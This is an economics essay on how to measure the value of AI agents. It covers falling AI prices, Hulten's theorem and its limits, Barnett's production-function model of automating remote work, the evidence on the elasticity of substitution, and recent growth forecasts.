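AI spending is a poor measure of value because prices are falling so fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at between five- and tenfold a year. It also cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that range from about threefold on one mathematics test to more than 24-fold on another.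 The rate varies widely by task, but even the slowest of these price falls would be extraordinary for human labour.

In the bookkeeping example, clients who bought no extra hours spent $3.6 billion less after the price fell, and they gained exactly that amount. Price cuts and discounts similarly reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Customers gained roughly the same amount, which is about two-thirds of everything clients spent on Upwork in the quarter. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its Opus 5.5 model also cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer with a fixed number of tasks would get the same work done, but Anthropic's accounts would show a fall in that customer's spending.

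Multiplying Anthropic's 12-fold revenue growth by Epoch AI's 13-fold price fall would overstate how much more work its models do than a year ago, at about 160 times as much. The 13-fold fall is for a fixed standard of performance, and many customers have moved to better models that cost more to run. Capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Scarce computing can also become more expensive, as it did for Anthropic, which bought $5 billion of it at short notice in the third quarter.

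Some use of agents doesn't appear as spending. OpenAI's researchers, for example, don't pay for the company's coding agents. Epoch AI valued the researchers' use at the prices customers pay and found that its value had recently been doubling about every month.

Spending also doesn't reflect improvements in quality. If a better agent at the same $5 price succeeded at the café manager's spreadsheet 60 percent of the time instead of 30, each attempt would save her an extra $60 in freelancer fees on average, but her spending on AI would stay the same.

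## Estimates for the whole economy

Estimates of what AI will add to national output differ even more than estimates of what people will pay for it. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thinks automating remote work could make the American economy more than ten times as large. Both start with the share of work that AI could take over, but they differ on how plentiful that work will become. Barnett's estimate also depends on whether the rest of the economy can use so much of it.

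### A rule for small changes

Acemoglu's method rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It extends to the whole economy the idea that a small price cut is worth current spending times the percentage cut. Suppose an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP, and it learns to produce 1 percent more from the same inputs. Total output then rises by 0.04 percent. In general,

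percentage gain in output = λ · percentage gain in the industry's productivity

where λ is the industry's sales divided by GDP.

The gain does not depend on who buys the industry's goods or how easily they could switch to something else. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which firms already use their resources as well as they can, so rearranging those resources after a small improvement adds almost nothing to the gain.

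Clients spend about $5 billion a year through Upwork and Fiverr. If that work took 10 percent fewer resources, the gain would be about $500 million, which is tiny for a national economy. So Cunningham's old argument from low demand is right for small improvements.

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. He starts from an estimate that about 20 percent of American work is exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that work within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. AI would therefore affect 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggest a saving of about 27 percent of labour costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a ten-year rise of 0.66 percent in total factor productivity,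 the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

The theorem is sound for a change this small, but its inputs are disputable. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of them and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving also comes from people working with assistants, whereas an agent that does bookkeeping at a tenth of the human price saves 90 percent of the labour cost. Replacing 27 percent with 90 percent, and changing nothing else, raises his estimate to about 2.2 percent.

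### Why the rule fails for large changes

Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that losing a given fraction of either would do the same damage. That is about right for a loss of 1 percent but badly wrong for a loss of half, because shoppers can go to another store while a factory can't run without power. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses this example to show that the theorem is only an approximation, and works out the next term in that approximation.

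In a simple version of their model, in which workers can't change industries, the change in the logarithm of output is approximately

λ · x + ½ · λ · (1 − λ) · (1 − 1/σ) · x²

Here x is the change in the logarithm of the industry's productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between its product and everything else. The first term is Hulten's, and the second is zero if σ is 1, negative if σ is lower and positive if σ is higher. Because the second term depends on the square of x, it hardly matters for small changes but can outweigh the first term for large ones.

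When σ is below 1, bad shocks do more harm and good shocks bring less benefit than the theorem implies. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi find that including the second term raises the estimated loss from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. For a sudden abundance of remote work, the theorem would overstate the benefit, because once firms have all the bookkeeping they can use, more of it is worth little unless it can replace something else.

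### Barnett's model

Even the corrected approximation breaks down if remote work becomes 100 times as plentiful. Barnett therefore uses a complete production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output:

Y = A · [α · R^ρ + (1 − α) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work and A is general productivity. Barnett sets α, remote work's initial share, at 0.34, his estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely. If R, N and A all equal 1 today, Y also equals 1.

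His pessimistic case has σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As agents increase R, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches an upper limit of 1/0.66, or 1.52 times its present level.

Barnett also assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to other work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 were remote and 17 of them move, so the number doing other work rises from 66 to 83, a factor of 1.26. The limit on output rises by the same factor, to 1.91. Much of the gain in this case therefore depends on former office workers finding useful in-person work.

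In the optimistic case, σ is 10, so ρ is 0.9. If R rises 100-fold, R^ρ is 63, and multiplying by 0.34 gives 21.5. Other work adds 0.8, for a total of 22.3. Output rises by a factor of 22.3^(1/0.9), or about 31. If R rises 1,000-fold, output rises about 300-fold.

Barnett thinks the optimistic case is more likely, but he considers a tenfold expansion probable, not a 300-fold one. A tenfold expansion within a decade would mean growth of more than 25 percent a year. The increase in R he considers would require tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that running ten billion of them continuously would take the computing power of about 250 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and thinks the world could have that much in the early 2030s.

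The results for other elasticities, with half of the displaced workers moving in the 100-fold case, are:

| σ | Rise in output from 10% more remote work | Output with 100 times as much | Remote work's share of income with 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.4 times | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.9 times | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 5.6 times | 34% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 17 times | 82% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 26 times | 93% |
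| 10 | 3.4% | 31 times | 96% |

The last column shows the share of national income that would go to suppliers of remote work, by then mostly the providers of agents. With σ at 0.5, agents help to nearly double output, but suppliers of remote work receive 0.6 percent of it. That is about 1.2 percent of today's output, compared with the 34 percent they receive now. The argument from wages would therefore overestimate the providers' revenue almost 30-fold.

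Something similar has happened in farming and computing. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm and about $4 as corn chips, because most of the money goes to the people who transport, process and sell it. Computers are used throughout the economy, but business investment in computer equipment and software is only around 4 percent of GDP.

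Barnett's choice of 0.34 for α is also questionable, because it is remote work's share of a list of tasks and the formula calls for its share of income. Dingel and Neiman's estimate that remote-capable jobs earn 46 percent of wages would raise the limit without reallocation from 1.52 to 1.85. But the formula also leaves out capital, such as buildings and machinery, which earns about 40 percent of American income. If capital stayed fixed, Barnett's remote work would account for 34 percent of the other 60 percent, or about 20 percent of all income, and the limit would fall to 1.26. That is too low over ten years, because firms would use some of the extra output to add capital.

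### Evidence for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people also stopped working, which could explain most of that fall. Barnett reasons that if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, output would have dropped much further. Fitting his formula to American data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

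The switch is weak evidence because most people who went home kept doing the same tasks. An accountant who starts working from home moves from N to R in Barnett's data, but her work hasn't changed. The tasks that went remote were also those best suited to remote work. Their success shows that accounting at home can replace accounting in an office, but not that accounting at home can replace nursing or bricklaying. The US government also spent heavily to support households and firms, so GDP fell less than it would have otherwise.

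Barnett acknowledges that the small fall in output could also mean that the elasticity is low but many more tasks can be done remotely than he estimated. He argues that the distinction matters little because the gain from automating those tasks would be very large either way, but in his own formula it changes the size of the gain a lot. If the remote share is 60 percent instead of 34 and σ is 0.5, output can rise at most 2.5-fold, or 4.4-fold if half of the displaced workers move. Both increases would be enormous, but far smaller than 31-fold.

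He next cites a review of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most lie between 1 and 3, but journals seem to favour low estimates, and correcting for this may put the true figure closer to 4. However, skilled work is not the same as remote work. A surgeon is highly skilled but has to be in the operating theatre, while a call-centre worker may need little training and can work from home.

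For his pessimistic case, Barnett uses the elasticity between food and other goods, which studies often put at 0.5. People need to eat no matter what else they have, so he expects remote work to be easier to replace than food. But 0.5 may be too high. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of how firms combine materials and labour that find elasticities well below 1, and sometimes very close to zero.

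Those studies cover short periods, in which firms have little time to change how they work. A hospital that gets unlimited free record-keeping can't treat more patients next month, but within ten years it could redesign its wards so that nurses spend almost no time on records. The relevant elasticity for agents is therefore probably higher than these estimates, though not necessarily above 1.

### How a high elasticity can disappear

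Barnett's formula keeps σ the same however much remote work there is. A real economy might not, because firms use the easiest substitutions first.

In a hypothetical economy that consists entirely of retailing, a unit of online sales takes three remote workers and one in-person worker to pack and deliver, while a unit of store sales takes one remote worker and three in-person workers. Customers don't care how they shop. With 34 remote workers and 66 in-person workers, the economy produces 4.5 units online and 20.5 in stores, or 25 in total.

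If eight agents that can do remote work become available, retailers give up one unit of store sales, which frees three in-person workers and one remote worker. Together with the agents, these workers can produce three units online, so total sales rise by two. Eight extra in-person workers would also have raised total sales by two. Anyone measuring the elasticity at this point would find that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. Barnett's formula would then imply that 100 times as much remote work makes output almost 35 times as large.

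But sales cannot exceed 66 units, which is 2.64 times the starting level. At that point all 66 in-person workers are packing and delivering online orders, so adding more agents doesn't increase sales. The measured elasticity was accurate for small changes but can't be used to predict the effect of large ones.

The example shows that even a reliable estimate of a high elasticity today wouldn't justify the 31-fold figure. It doesn't show that the true limit is low, because a real economy has thousands of industries and more ways to adapt, including robots that could pack the orders.

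### Estimates from 2026

Most recent estimates assume an elasticity below 1. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back all the others "weak links", an idea that builds on Kremer's O-ring model. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth can speed up greatly only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which Jones assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs to production. If AI replaced all of that labour, GDP would rise by only 19 percent.

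If the supply of the automated input is unlimited and nobody moves to other work, Barnett's formula also gives a gain of 19 percent for a half share when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0.5, the gain is 100 percent, more than five times as large, though both values of σ count as pessimistic in this debate.

Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model in which AI also helps produce new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, but the date suggests roughly how long the weak links delay the acceleration.

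Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti underestimate how quickly AI will automate work. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, but the post predicts at least 30 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* also reports much faster growth. Its simulation shows that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so a low elasticity alone doesn't guarantee slow growth.

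The shortest-term forecasts also depend mostly on the pace of automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, compares three scenarios in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. All three set σ at 0.5, so the 20-fold difference between the lowest and highest comes from other assumptions, mainly how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task.

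In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because those workers now do the scarce tasks. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Barnett assumes that half of displaced workers move to other jobs but does not account for how long they spend looking.

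The number of tasks that agents take over therefore matters more for GDP in 2030 than the elasticity does. Once agents can do all remote work cheaply, the elasticity matters most, especially whether it stays above 1 as remote work becomes abundant. If it doesn't, the share of work that agents still can't do limits how much output can grow. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no reallocation, cutting that share from 66 to 33 percent raises the limit from 1.5-fold to 3-fold.

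### Can a remote-work market reveal the elasticity?

Stanton and Thomas's elasticity of 3.61 describes hiring on a single freelance platform, so it doesn't show whether bookkeeping could replace cooking or construction. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms in the same industry usually sell good substitutes, while the products of different industries usually complement each other. They warn that "the leap from micro-estimates to macro-effects can be hazardous".

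Spending shares look more promising, because in Barnett's formula remote work's share rises as it gets cheaper only if σ is above 1. At the firms Ramp studied, AI's share of spending rose while AI prices were falling. This doesn't show that σ is above 1, because AI was also learning to do new tasks throughout that period, which can raise its share at any value of σ. Separating the two effects would require tracking spending on work that AI could already do well at the start, along with everything else the same firms buy.

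Computing is an example of a much larger change. An ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. This suggests that calculation is a poor substitute for most other work. The example is less informative about agents, because they can also write the program, decide what to calculate and act on the answer.

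Offshoring is the closest precedent within remote work, but it was far too small to test Barnett's prediction. The Indian and Philippine offshoring industries are only about an eighth the size of remote-capable American employment. In Barnett's formula, an eighth more remote work raises output by about 4 percent whether σ is 0.5 or 10. The two results differ by only about a third of a percentage point, which twenty years of ordinary changes in the economy would easily hide.
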